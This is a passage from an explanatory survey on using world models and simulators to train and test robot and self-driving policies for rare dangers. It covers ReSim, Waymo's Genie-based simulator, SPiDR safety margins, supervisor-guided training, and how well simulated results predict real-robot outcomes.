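The error of 0.58 on real video comes from the network that estimates the path, so no world model could be expected to do much better. The CARLA clips roughly halved the error above 0.58, even though the test used only careful driving. They also added 4.4 points when ReSim was used to choose between policies. Each policy scored about 47 by itself, so ReSim's choices were a big improvement, but averaging the two planned paths scored 66.8 without a simulator.

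The evidence on dangerous driving is weaker. Fifteen people each answered 40 questions comparing videos of the same dangerous manoeuvre from Vista and the two versions of ReSim. They chose ReSim most often for realism and for following the path. Nobody had filmed a real car making these manoeuvres in these places, so the study could test how convincing people found the crashes but couldn't check whether they were correct.

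Other limits matter more for safety. ReSim takes the car's path as its input, not the steering and braking commands, so it can't show whether a car that brakes hard on a wet road will stop or skid. It generates only the front camera's view. In one failure that Yang and colleagues report, the car drives through a parapet. A policy trained on such videos could learn that parapets are harmless. Nobody had yet trained a policy inside ReSim, so its effect on accidents was unknown.

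### Borrowing knowledge from a general video model

ReSim's dangerous scenarios are limited to what CARLA can simulate, which doesn't include furniture floating down a street. Large video models are trained on footage that covers far more of the world than any driving simulator or fleet does.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3. Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos and generates scenes a user can move around in. Waymo trained it further to generate the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would record. The example scenes include a flooded cul-de-sac, a street on fire, a tornado, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road.

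Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by placing the other road users and traffic lights, or by changing how the Waymo car drives. They can also supply an ordinary dashcam video, which the model converts into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. This could be a cheap source of dangerous scenes, since people post many dashcam videos of accidents.

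Reconstructed scenes, such as Gaussian splats, break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded what the car would now see. Waymo says its own model stays realistic and consistent in these cases.

It does so by inventing whatever is missing, and whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Suppose the delivery robot turns down a corridor that nobody filmed. A reconstruction shows holes and smears, which make it obvious that data is missing. A generative model shows a believable corridor, perhaps with the stairs in the wrong place. This may not matter for training, and the "digital cousins" experiment suggests that a variety of believable corridors could be better than one exact copy. But an invented corridor would be a poor way to check that the robot is safe in that particular building.

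The bigger uncertainty is the lidar. Waymo gives no measure of whether the lidar returns its model generates match real ones, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Genie 3 may have learned what a flood looks like from many videos of floods, but ordinary video contains no lidar. The model has to derive the lidar returns from Waymo's own recordings, few of which can show a flooded street.

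Floods and fires are hard cases for lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Still water can reflect a pulse away from the car, so the sensor gets no reading, and smoke can send it back early, so empty air looks solid. If the simulator instead shows floodwater as a flat, solid surface, a policy could learn to treat it as road. The announcement also doesn't mention simulated radar. Waymo's cars carry radar, which Waymo values because it works in heavy rain, fog and dust, so it may matter most in the kinds of scene the new simulator is for.

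Waymo could test the lidar data its model generates fairly easily, by taking a rare event that one of its cars recorded, giving the model only the camera images, and comparing the generated lidar with the car's. The company may well have done this, but it has not published a result. Researchers outside Waymo do check simulated lidar against real data. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) presents a world model that generates lidar directly, can change the weather from a text description, and was evaluated mainly on Waymo's public dataset. Such comparisons are possible only for scenes that somebody has recorded.

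*HelloWorld* (2026), another driving simulator that starts from general video, first generates the views from seven cameras and then derives the lidar data from them. This keeps the two sensors consistent, but perhaps more so than on a real car, where one sensor often detects what another misses. If the model leaves a cyclist out of the camera images, the cyclist will probably be missing from the lidar data too.

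Video models are improving quickly. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes the successor to Genie 3, which was released in October 2026 and has more advanced physics and natural human motion. Better physics should make simulated floods more believable, but it wouldn't show that the simulated lidar returns are right.

### How much an invented danger should count

Once engineers can generate a danger at will, they have to decide how often the policy should meet it. The average cost that a safety budget limits is

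$$C = \sum_k f_k\, c_k$$

Here fₖ is the average number of times the robot meets danger k per delivery, and cₖ is the average cost of each encounter. A simulator can estimate cₖ, but fₖ has to come from real-world data.

Suppose the delivery robot meets sunlit stairs in one real delivery out of 100, and the engineers put them in half of all simulated deliveries to give it enough practice. If the robot falls in 0.5% of these encounters, it falls in 0.25% of simulated deliveries, which is 25 times the budget of one fall in 10,000 deliveries. In the real building it would fall once in 20,000 deliveries, which is half the budget. A training algorithm that applied the budget to the unweighted fall rate in simulation would make the robot far too cautious. The engineers can correct this by giving each simulated fall at the stairs a fiftieth of its normal weight.

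Perhaps nobody knows fₖ to within a factor of ten for floods or wrong-way drivers. A developer can still require a low cₖ for each danger separately, which is safer than relying on a guess about how rare that danger is.

### What the data costs

The resources needed to produce the data are measured in different units, and some of the largest don't appear in the research papers because someone else had already supplied them. The table gives approximate figures for some of the systems covered so far and for BioAgent-World, a simulator for laboratory robots. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

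| Data | People's time | Real-world machine time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's recordings of a platform game | 160 hours | none | 2,700 GPU-hours per world model |
| Laboratory robot, 2,200 real demonstrations | 73.6 hours | 36.8 robot-hours | – |
| Laboratory robot, 2,200 simulated demonstrations | 3 hours | none | up to 60 GPU-hours |
| KE:SAI's driving policy | existing data | 1,800 car-hours | under 192 GPU-hours |
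| ReSim | existing data | at least 1,700 car-hours | 13,400 GPU-hours |
| One real encounter with a once-per-million-mile danger | – | 1 million miles, or 50,000 car-hours | – |

The processors differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, with a similar amount of real driving data, training ReSim to generate the world took about 70 times as many GPU-hours as training KE:SAI's policy to drive.

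Running ReSim also takes a lot of computing. An A100 processor needs two minutes to generate four seconds of video, so each simulated hour takes 30 GPU-hours. Simulating a million ordinary miles would take 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would be wasteful because most of those miles are uneventful. A thousand dangerous scenes of 20 seconds each would take only about 170 GPU-hours. More recent systems are faster, and NVIDIA describes its OmniDreams world model as running in real time. Waymo mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with millions of real ones a week, but doesn't say how much computing the simulation takes.

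The laboratory figures come from *BioAgent-World* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which makes the most direct comparison between real and simulated data. The robot handles test tubes, caps, plates and pipettes. For each of 11 skills, such as uncapping a tube, the researchers collected 200 demonstrations from people operating the robot and 200 from a simulated copy of the laboratory. A real demonstration took about two minutes of somebody's time, and a simulated one took about five seconds. It isn't clear whether the simulated figure includes scanning the laboratory and building the copy.

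They then trained three kinds of policy on each set and ran 1,320 trials on the real robot. Policies trained only on simulated data kept 87% to 92% of the success rate of those trained on real data. But the best of the three failed about a third more often when trained on simulated data, 54 times in 220 trials compared with 40. The trials don't show how many of the extra failures were spills or breakages and how many were harmless.

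Simulated data also needs careful screening. In a separate check of 90 simulated demonstrations, basic tests accepted 88, of which 10 were wrong. For example, a recording of picking up a lid can be complete even though the lid slipped out of the gripper. When Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each action had achieved its purpose, they caught all 10 without rejecting any of the 78 good ones.

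### Choosing which measurement to pay for

Even a mostly simulated approach needs some real measurements, and some are much more useful than others. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose between them. Their system keeps several versions of the simulator that all fit the observations so far, and runs the same task in each. If the robot succeeds in all of them or fails in all of them, the differences between versions don't matter for that task, so there is no reason to measure them. If it succeeds in only some, a measurement could settle whether the robot can do the task.

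In the simplest case, the risk of a wrong decision is

$$R = \sum_s w_s \min(P_s,\ 1 - P_s)$$

Here Pₛ is the probability that the robot can do task s, judging by the candidates and how likely each one is, and wₛ is the task's importance. The risk is greatest when Pₛ is one half. The value of a possible measurement q is the expected fall in risk divided by the cost of measuring:

$$V(q) = \frac{R_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{after } q}]}{c(q)}$$

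The cost c(q) covers measurement time, any tools, and resetting the scene afterwards. The system takes the highest-value measurement, updates the probabilities, and chooses again.

The researchers tested this on placing a tube in a water bath. The tube fits with 2 millimetres to spare, and the bath could be in its expected position or 8 millimetres to either side. The system could take distance readings at 147 points, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre. With one reading, it identified the right position in 7 of 9 cases, compared with 4 of 9 when it chose the point at random. With three readings, it was right in all 9, while random choice was right in 5, fewer than the system got right with a single chosen reading.

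The test covered only nine cases, and all of it took place in simulation, including the "real" bath. In every case, one of the three candidates was correct. If the bath had been 20 millimetres out, the system would have had no candidate to match, just as a simulator's engineers have none for a danger they haven't thought of.

Wrongly approving a task and wrongly rejecting it are not equally bad for safety, but the simple formula treats them as if they were. The general version by Zhang and colleagues allows a different penalty for each mistake. Using different penalties can change which measurement comes first.

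Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have an hour for one measurement. They could check the depth camera at the sunlit stairs, where they think there is a 10% chance that the robot is unsafe, or the carpet in a distant corridor, where there is a 50% chance that it gets lost. Either measurement would fully answer its question. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, the risk is 0.1 for the stairs and 0.5 for the carpet, so they should measure the carpet. Now suppose that wrongly approving the stairs has a penalty of 100 and the other penalties stay at 1. Without a measurement, approving the stairs has an expected penalty of 10, while closing them has an expected penalty of 0.9, because there is a 90% chance that the closure is unnecessary. The engineers would do better to close them, so the risk for the stairs is 0.9. This is higher than the carpet's 0.5, so they should measure the stairs.

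## Training with a margin for the simulator's errors

An hour of measurement at the sunlit stairs will improve the simulator but won't remove all its errors. If the engineers know roughly how large the remaining errors are, they can train the policy to a stricter limit in simulation than the one it has to meet in the building. How much stricter depends on how much harm a small error can do. A small error can do a lot of harm over a long run because the robot is exposed to it at every step.

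### When real sensor data changes the policy's choice

Suppose the simulated wheels, brakes and floors are perfect and only the simulated camera is wrong. When the simulated delivery robot and the real one stand in the same place, the policy receives slightly different images and may choose different actions. Let e be the highest probability, at any step, that the two actions differ.

Many policies choose actions partly at random, so acting "differently" on two images needs a definition. Suppose a policy turns left with probability 0.60 on the simulated image and 0.59 on the real one, and otherwise drives straight. The random choices on the two images can be paired so that the actions differ only 1% of the time, which is the lowest rate possible. Statisticians call this lowest rate the total variation distance.

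While the choices match, both robots stay in the same place and reach the next step together. The probability that they match for T steps in a row is at least (1 − e)^T, which gives a limit on the probability that the two runs diverge:

$$P(\text{diverge within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-e)^T$$

A robot that makes ten decisions a second on a 90-second delivery makes 900 decisions. With e = 0.001, the limit is about 0.59, so even if the policy makes the same choice 99.9% of the time, the simulation guarantees very little about a whole delivery. Lowering the limit to 0.01 requires an e of about 0.00001, or roughly one mismatch in 100 deliveries.

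Until the runs diverge, the real robot falls only if the simulated one does. The real robot's probability of falling is therefore at most the simulated robot's probability of falling plus the probability that the runs diverge. If the engineers accept one fall in 10,000 deliveries and reserve half of that allowance for camera errors, they can allow only one mismatch in 20,000 deliveries, which is one in 18 million decisions.

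The limit is this strict because it counts every mismatch as a possible fall. Most mismatches are harmless, since the robot sees its new position and corrects its course, as the bottle-collecting boat did. A worst-case bound does not account for these corrections, because it is calculated without any assumptions about what happens after the runs diverge. If the engineers can show that a mismatch matters only during the 20 decisions nearest the stairs, the limit for e = 0.001 falls from 59% to 2%.

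The e in this formula can't be an average, though. Suppose the choices always match at 899 of the 900 steps and never match at the remaining one, where the sun blinds the depth camera. The average mismatch is about 0.001, but the runs diverge on every delivery.

Comparing actions makes more sense than comparing pixels because the robot's actions cause the harm. If the simulated carpet has the wrong pattern, nearly every pixel on the floor is wrong, but a policy that ignores carpet patterns will drive the same way. A few missing depth readings at the top step change little of the image, but they can make the policy continue instead of braking. Engineers can also measure this easily, without letting the robot drive near the stairs on its own. They record real images at known positions, render the same views in the simulator and compare the policy's outputs. The result applies only to the policy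 tested, so they have to repeat the comparison after retraining.

An exact comparison of actions counts steering at 10.0 degrees and steering at 10.1 degrees as a mismatch, so a policy with continuous controls might never produce a match. A more useful bound would account for the size of the difference.

### How errors in motion add up

As and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for errors in motion, in the paper that presents their training method, SPiDR:

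$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}$$

- C_real(π) is the expected total cost of policy π on the real robot, and C_sim(π) is its average over the randomised simulators.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A cost that occurs t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value.
- L limits how sensitive the future cost is to the robot's state. If the state changes by one unit, the expected future cost on the real robot changes by at most L.
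- D̄ is the average discrepancy between the next state in simulation and the next state in reality, over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. For predictable motion, this is simply the distance between the two next states. Where chance plays a part, it is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated outcomes to turn them into the real ones.

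One step's error moves the robot by about D̄, which changes its future cost by at most L times D̄. Summing over all discounted steps multiplies this bound by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. If L is 1 and D̄ is 0.01, the errors can add up to 0.99 to the cost. A designer who needs the real cost to stay within 5 would therefore have to keep the simulated cost at or below 4.01.

That margin looks manageable, but its size depends heavily on L. At the top of a staircase, moving the robot five centimetres might turn a safe delivery into a certain fall. If a fall counts as 1 and distances are in metres, L is at least 20, and an error of one centimetre per step requires a margin of 19.8, almost four times the budget. With the delivery robot's budget of 0.0001, the simulator would have to predict each step to within a thousandth of a millimetre even if L were only 1.

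Discounting also gives too little weight to late falls. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a fall one minute into a delivery counts as only 0.0024 of a fall, so a robot could meet a discounted budget and still fall often towards the end of its deliveries. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the same fall count as 0.55, but it also raises the multiplier from 99 to 999, so the simulator has to be ten times as accurate for the same margin.

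Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a version of the bound that counts mismatches instead of distances and so doesn't need L. If the cost of a step is at most c_max, and the simulated robot's next state fails to match the real one's with average probability e, the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, e$$

They apply the argument to motion, but it also works for sensing if the cost depends only on the robot's state, because a mismatched action then affects the cost only through the next state. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, one mismatched action in 10,000 can add as much as 0.99 to the cost. A designer who allowed for both this and the motion error above would have 3.02 of the original 5 left.

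### How plain randomisation exceeds its budget

Plain domain randomisation leaves no such margin because it ignores the second term of the bound. The real building may be like one of the more dangerous simulated versions, such as the one with the slippery floor in the earlier example. It may also be worse than every simulated version if all the simulators are wrong in the same direction.

As and colleagues construct a small example of this shared error. A robot has two actions, and each leads either to a harmless state or to one that costs 1 at every later step. The costly state also earns the reward, so the robot wants to reach it. Setting the size of the error to one percentage point gives these chances of ending up there:

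| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 51% | 52% |
| Second action | 50% | 51% |

The budget allows 51%. Domain randomisation picks the first action, which earns more and just meets the budget in every simulator. In reality, the policy then exceeds the budget. Only the second action is safe. The simulators all give the same figures, so changing their weights in the average makes no difference.

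The excess is tiny here but can be large elsewhere. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained policies for a simulated robot to reach goals without touching hazards, with a cost budget of 10. With domain randomisation, the average cost was 9.63 in training and 35.92 in new simulated conditions outside the training range. A policy trained in a single simulator without randomisation did no worse, at 29.62. In a simulated car-following task with a budget of 20, randomisation reduced the cost in new conditions from 30.98 to 21.58, which was still over budget.

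Designers might respond by randomising more widely. As and colleagues tried this with a simulated race car, training it on a simple model of motion and testing it on one that included tyre forces. They widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its budget. Varying the throttle can't make up for tyre forces that are missing from every version of the training model.

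### Charging for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR charges the policy for the second term of the bound during training. Ideally, the charge for each action would be γL/(1 − γ) times the discrepancy between simulation and reality for that action. Nobody can calculate this in simulation, because both L and the discrepancy depend on the real robot. As and colleagues use the disagreement between simulators as a substitute, which takes only computing time. Training works like this:

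1. Start many simulators in parallel, each with its own random settings, such as motor strength or friction. Give each one a panel of n further simulators with other random settings.
2. Let the policy choose an action. The main simulator calculates the next state, the reward and the cost c.
3. Have every simulator on the panel calculate the next state from the same starting state and action.
4. Calculate the variance of the panel's predictions for each number that describes the state, and add these up to get v.
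5. Record the cost of the step as c + λv, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.
6. Train the policy on these records with any algorithm that enforces a budget, and keep the original budget d.

For example, if the panel's predictions typically lie 0.1 from their average, v is 0.01. With λ = 10, this adds 0.1 to the action's cost, as much as a one-in-ten chance of a collision with a cost of 1 would add. The policy may still take the action, but doing so uses up budget. Rolling slowly along a level corridor has almost no extra cost, because all the simulators predict nearly the same next position.

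On the three simulated tasks where As and colleagues varied the panel size, policies trained with eight or more simulators stayed within budget, and using up to 32 barely slowed training. A full training run took less than an hour on one graphics card. Engineers still have to decide which settings to vary, and a sensitivity ranking of suspected errors is a good place to start.

A simpler way to leave a margin is to lower the budget in simulation, as in the example with 4.01. As and colleagues tried this on their real race car, but it exceeded its real budget even when the simulated budget was zero. This was partly because the training algorithm never reached zero cost in simulation. A lower budget also applies the same caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

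### Two tests on real robots

The race car, a remote-controlled model, had to reach a goal without hitting tyre obstacles. The cost of a collision rose with the car's speed, and leaving the arena also had a cost. The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 at every time step in which any joint was beyond 75% of its limit, because overextended legs can hit each other and cause a fall or serious damage. The researchers trained five policies for each setting of λ. They ran each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times.

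On both robots, plain domain randomisation met its budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within budget in both. Using a different learning algorithm on the Go1 gave the same result. With SPiDR's extra caution, the Go1 followed commands about as well as with plain randomisation, and the car performed better because the less cautious policies drove fast and overshot the goal.

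The Go1 completed all 50 of its SPiDR trials without falling, though its true fall rate could still be as high as about 6%. With RAMU, a competing method for robust training, the robot followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But the RAMU policy was trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the value of SPiDR's penalty.

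The result is also a weaker test of zero-shot safety because the researchers used the real robot to choose λ. They first estimated the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of λ that made the penalty about as large as an ordinary cost. They then tested policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost came close to the budget. For the car they chose 45, the lowest of the four positive values they tried.

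The first and most cautious policy ran on the robot without any real-world feedback, and it was safe because the researchers' initial guess for λ was high enough. The later policies relied on real test results, and the procedure deliberately moves towards the limit with only a few trials to locate it. This is acceptable for a model car among tyres, but with a delivery robot near stairs, every reduction in λ would risk a fall. Tangri and Calliess also found that SPiDR stayed safe on their three simulated tasks, but only with a penalty tuned separately for each.

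### What the guarantee leaves out

SPiDR's safety theorem assumes an ideal penalty, which for every action is at least as large as the harm that the simulator's error could do. The penalised cost in simulation then can't be lower than the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalised cost within the budget also keeps the real cost within it. This improves on earlier guarantees for safe transfer, which, according to *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, held only if the safety-related dynamics stayed the same.

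In practice, the theorem applies only if λv is at least as large as the ideal penalty. The proof by As and colleagues that v can bound the true discrepancy relies mainly on the assumptions that reality is close to the simulators' average and that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread. Even then, the bound includes a term for the distance between reality and that average. Adding more simulators doesn't shrink this term, and the algorithm doesn't add it to the cost, so λ must be large enough to cover it.

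Variance also shrinks faster than the error it is used to estimate. If the spread of the predictions falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the true error shrinks in proportion, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value, but the margin required by the bound falls only to a tenth. The penalty may therefore be too small for a slight disagreement that persists throughout a run.

The more serious problem is an error that all the simulators share. In the example with two actions, every simulator is identical, so any spread in their predictions comes from chance. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, v is 0.2499 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one, so the penalty is slightly higher for the safe action.

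The delivery robot could run into the same problem. Driving slowly in a straight line is about the most predictable thing it does. If none of the simulators models how the depth camera fails in the sun, they will all predict that the robot sees the top step and stops, so the policy would receive almost no extra penalty for approaching the stairs.

SPiDR seems to cope with some errors that all its training simulators share. In the simulated race-car test, none of the training simulators included tyre forces, and SPiDR was the only one of the four methods compared that stayed within budget. This is probably because when an action's outcome is sensitive to one simulator setting, it is often sensitive to others. In another task, where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, the simulators' predictions differed most for strong pushes and when the pole was nearly upright. A policy that avoids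 such situations will also avoid some unmodelled errors. Han and Feng found SPiDR less reliable. In their goal-reaching task, its cost rose from 9.95 in training to 11.20 in new conditions, just over the budget of 10. In their car-following task, its cost was 18.53, within the budget of 20.

The guarantee doesn't cover sensor errors, because it assumes that the policy knows the true state. The hardware tests nearly met this assumption. A motion-capture system tracked the race car from outside, and the Go1's joint sensors are accurate, which is one reason the researchers chose joint limits as the cost. As and colleagues also trained one policy on small greyscale images of the cart and pole, and it stayed within budget when the cart's motion changed. However, they calculated the penalty from the true state, which a simulator can supply, and tested the policy only in simulation. The experiment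 shows that SPiDR can train a policy that uses a camera, but not that the method protects against a camera that behaves differently from the simulated one.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gameplay Filters*, trained a safety filter in simulation against an adversary that learned to cause failures, partly by exploiting possible differences between simulation and reality. The filter worked on two real four-legged robots while people tugged at them and on terrain that the simulator had not modelled. An adversary can find dangerous combinations that random settings would rarely produce, but it can create only the kinds of error that its designers allow.

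In Han and Feng's own method, the policy uses its experience after deployment to estimate which simulated conditions the new environment most resembles. At first it gives extra weight to the highest-cost outcomes that seem possible, and it becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. In the goal-reaching task it had an average cost of 8.86 in new conditions and earned more reward than SPiDR, which sometimes stopped the robot completely. The method assumes that the real world lies within the range of the training simulators, so it also doesn't protect against an error that they all share. Han and Feng have tested it only in simulation.

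### Training on the real vehicle under a supervisor

Engineers can avoid many of these errors by training the policy on the real machine, if something else prevents accidents. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, did this with a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drove at a constant 2 metres per second, and the policy used 20 lidar distances to choose a steering angle ten times a second. A safety filter called the supervisor checked every choice.

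The researchers calculated a set of safe states for the supervisor. They divided a map of the track into squares 2.5 centimetres wide and the car's heading into 41 angles. At first they counted every state on the track as safe. Then they removed each state from which all nine possible steering angles led off the track or to a state they had already removed, and repeated this until no more could be removed. From any remaining state, the car has at least one way to stay safe.

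During training, the supervisor used a model of the car to predict where the chosen steering angle would take it. If the predicted state was outside the safe set, a simple controller took over and steered towards the centre of the track. The policy's only feedback was a penalty of 1 for each intervention.

The policy started with random settings and needed only two laps, or about 800 steps. Training took ten minutes, including pauses for the car's computer to update the policy, and the car never crashed. The researchers then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. Both drove the real car:

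| | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, training track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Distance driven, training track | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Average steering angle, training track | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
| Lap time, new track | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |

The policy trained in simulation weaved from side to side and almost hit the track's edges several times. The policy trained on the car was much smoother, and training it took very little real driving.

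It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from avoiding the simulator, because the two policies also learned from different rewards. When the researchers tested both in simulation, the policy trained on the car was still much smoother, with a total path curvature of 34 on the training track, compared with 275 for the other policy. At least part of the advantage therefore seems to come from the supervisor's way of teaching, which would also work inside a simulator.

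In a separate set of simulated tests on four tracks, policies that had trained without crashing under the supervisor still crashed sometimes when they drove without it. On the hardest track, they completed 95% of their laps without a collision, compared with 70% after ordinary training. Since that is still about one crash in 20 laps, a robot near people should keep its supervisor after training.

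The supervisor also needs a lot of information and a backup controller before training starts. Evans and colleagues gave it a map of the track, the car's position and heading, a model of how the car moves, the set of safe states and a controller that could always steer back to safety. The model is a small simulator, but it needs to be accurate only one step ahead, or 20 centimetres at this speed. The model ignored sideways slip, which is reasonable for a small car at low speed but not for a car in a J-turn.

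For the delivery robot, the office's floor plan could serve as the map. If it marks the stairs, the supervisor can keep the robot away from them even when sunlight blinds the depth camera, and the policy can learn from real camera images, faults included. But the supervisor still has to estimate the robot's position, which the racing car did by comparing its lidar readings and wheel movements with the map. If lidar errors from a glass wall put the delivery robot's estimated position off by 30 centimetres, the supervisor might approve a move that takes it over the edge of the stairs. The safe set therefore needs a margin for position errors as well.

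A floor plan also leaves out people, open doors and parcels on the floor. The supervisor would have to detect these with the robot's own sensors, and anything it missed could cause a real accident while the policy was still learning.

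## Testing whether safe behaviour will transfer

The engineers eventually have to decide whether to let the delivery robot drive past real stairs. A good safety record in simulation isn't enough evidence, because a simulator error that hides a danger during training will also hide it during testing in the same simulator.

The most direct test is to run the same policies in matched simulated and real situations and check whether the simulated outcomes predict the real ones. The small-car experiment was this kind of comparison. Waymo has not published one for its World Model.

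Wang and colleagues point out that testing a policy in a simulator is more informative if the simulator is independent of the policy and covers the conditions the policy will meet. The simulator used to train a policy is therefore a poor choice for testing it.

### Ranking policies and predicting accident rates

Suppose the engineers test n policies. For policy i, Rᵢ is the real rate of some outcome, such as falls per delivery, and Pᵢ is the rate the simulator predicts. Researchers usually use one or more of these measures to report how well the two rates agree.

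**Pearson correlation** measures how close the results come to lying on a straight line:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(P_i-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}}$$

R̄ and P̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the real rate rises in exact proportion to changes in the predicted rate, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

**Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

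$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j v_{ij}$$

Here vᵢⱼ is zero if the simulator puts policies i and j in the right order, and |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if it doesn't. So vᵢⱼ is small when the simulator swaps two policies that perform almost equally well.

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the predicted and real rates:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |R_i - P_i|$$

A simulator can do perfectly on correlation and ranking while being badly wrong about safety. In this invented example, the delivery robot's budget is one fall per 10,000 deliveries:

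| Policy | Predicted falls per 10,000 | Real falls per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 10 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 16 |

The simulator ranks the three policies correctly by safety, with a correlation of exactly 1 and an MMRV of 0, but it can't be used to judge whether any of them is safe enough. It predicts that all three are within budget, when in reality even the slow one falls four times as often as the budget allows. The mean absolute error is 9.5 falls per 10,000 deliveries.

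MMRV is also misleading for rare events. Because the real rates are all so small, the MMRV would be only 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the simulator had ranked the three policies in exactly the wrong order. Anyone used to reading MMRV for success rates would mistake that for an excellent score.

### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large matched comparison run at Google DeepMind. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model predicts what the robot's four cameras will show, given a starting image and a planned sequence of arm positions.

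The robot was a pair of arms at a table, controlled by a policy that followed written instructions. The researchers tested eight versions of the policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated episode started from the real robot's first camera images. The policy then controlled the simulated arms for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The study included more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

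The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones but were too low, probably in part because of faults in the video. In one episode, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and a fault like that can make a run fail when it would have succeeded.

The researchers also tested less familiar conditions. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though both were calculated from only four kinds of change. In the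 videos, many of the failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

A simulator that underestimates how often a robot succeeds may still overestimate how safe it is, since a fault that makes an object vanish could remove a collision as easily as it ruins a grasp.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

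Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour, which would be risky to do with a real robot. They generated scenes and instructions, and had a language model discard unsuitable ones. Each scene had to contain a hazard, and the safe response had to depend on both the picture and the instruction. The situation also had to be ambiguous. For example, the instruction might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous. They left out instructions that are clearly dangerous from the wording alone, because a separate filter can refuse those without a simulation.

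In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *RedVLA*, using a conventional simulator and six instruction-following policies. Their program studies the arm's path in harmless runs, places a hazard such as a knife near that path, and moves it closer until the policy does something unsafe. It produced unsafe behaviour within ten adjustments in up to 95.5% of simulated episodes, depending on the policy. The researchers then set up comparable scenes for real robot arms that normally completed their tasks more than 90% of the time. The arms behaved unsafely in over 80% of trials when there was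 a knife on the target object or cups in the way, with ten trials per task. The researchers arranged the scenes to cause accidents, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary use.

Both studies show that a simulator can find real dangers. Neither measures how many it misses, as the possible outcomes make clear:

| | Real robot is unsafe | Real robot is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator shows unsafe behaviour | Confirmed danger | False alarm |
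| Simulator shows safe behaviour | Missed danger | Correct all-clear |

Real-world tests that rebuild only the scenes in which the simulator showed unsafe behaviour can't find the dangers it missed. Finding those means also rebuilding scenes in which nothing went wrong in simulation.

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers simulate 1,000 scenes and see unsafe behaviour in 40. They rebuild all 40, and the real robot is unsafe in 36. If it is also unsafe in 2% of the other 960 scenes, the simulator has missed about 19 of the 55 scenes in which the real robot is unsafe, or about a third. The engineers could estimate how many it missed by rebuilding a random sample of the 960. Even if they rebuilt 150 and the robot was safe in every one, they could be only 95% confident that it would be unsafe in fewer than 2% of the 960.

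### What a correlation of 0.989 measures

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real-robot results, one of the highest so far. The researchers trained a video world model on recordings of a robot arm and ran eight publicly available policies in it, producing 4,186 videos. They compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard of the same policies on real robots. With only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998.

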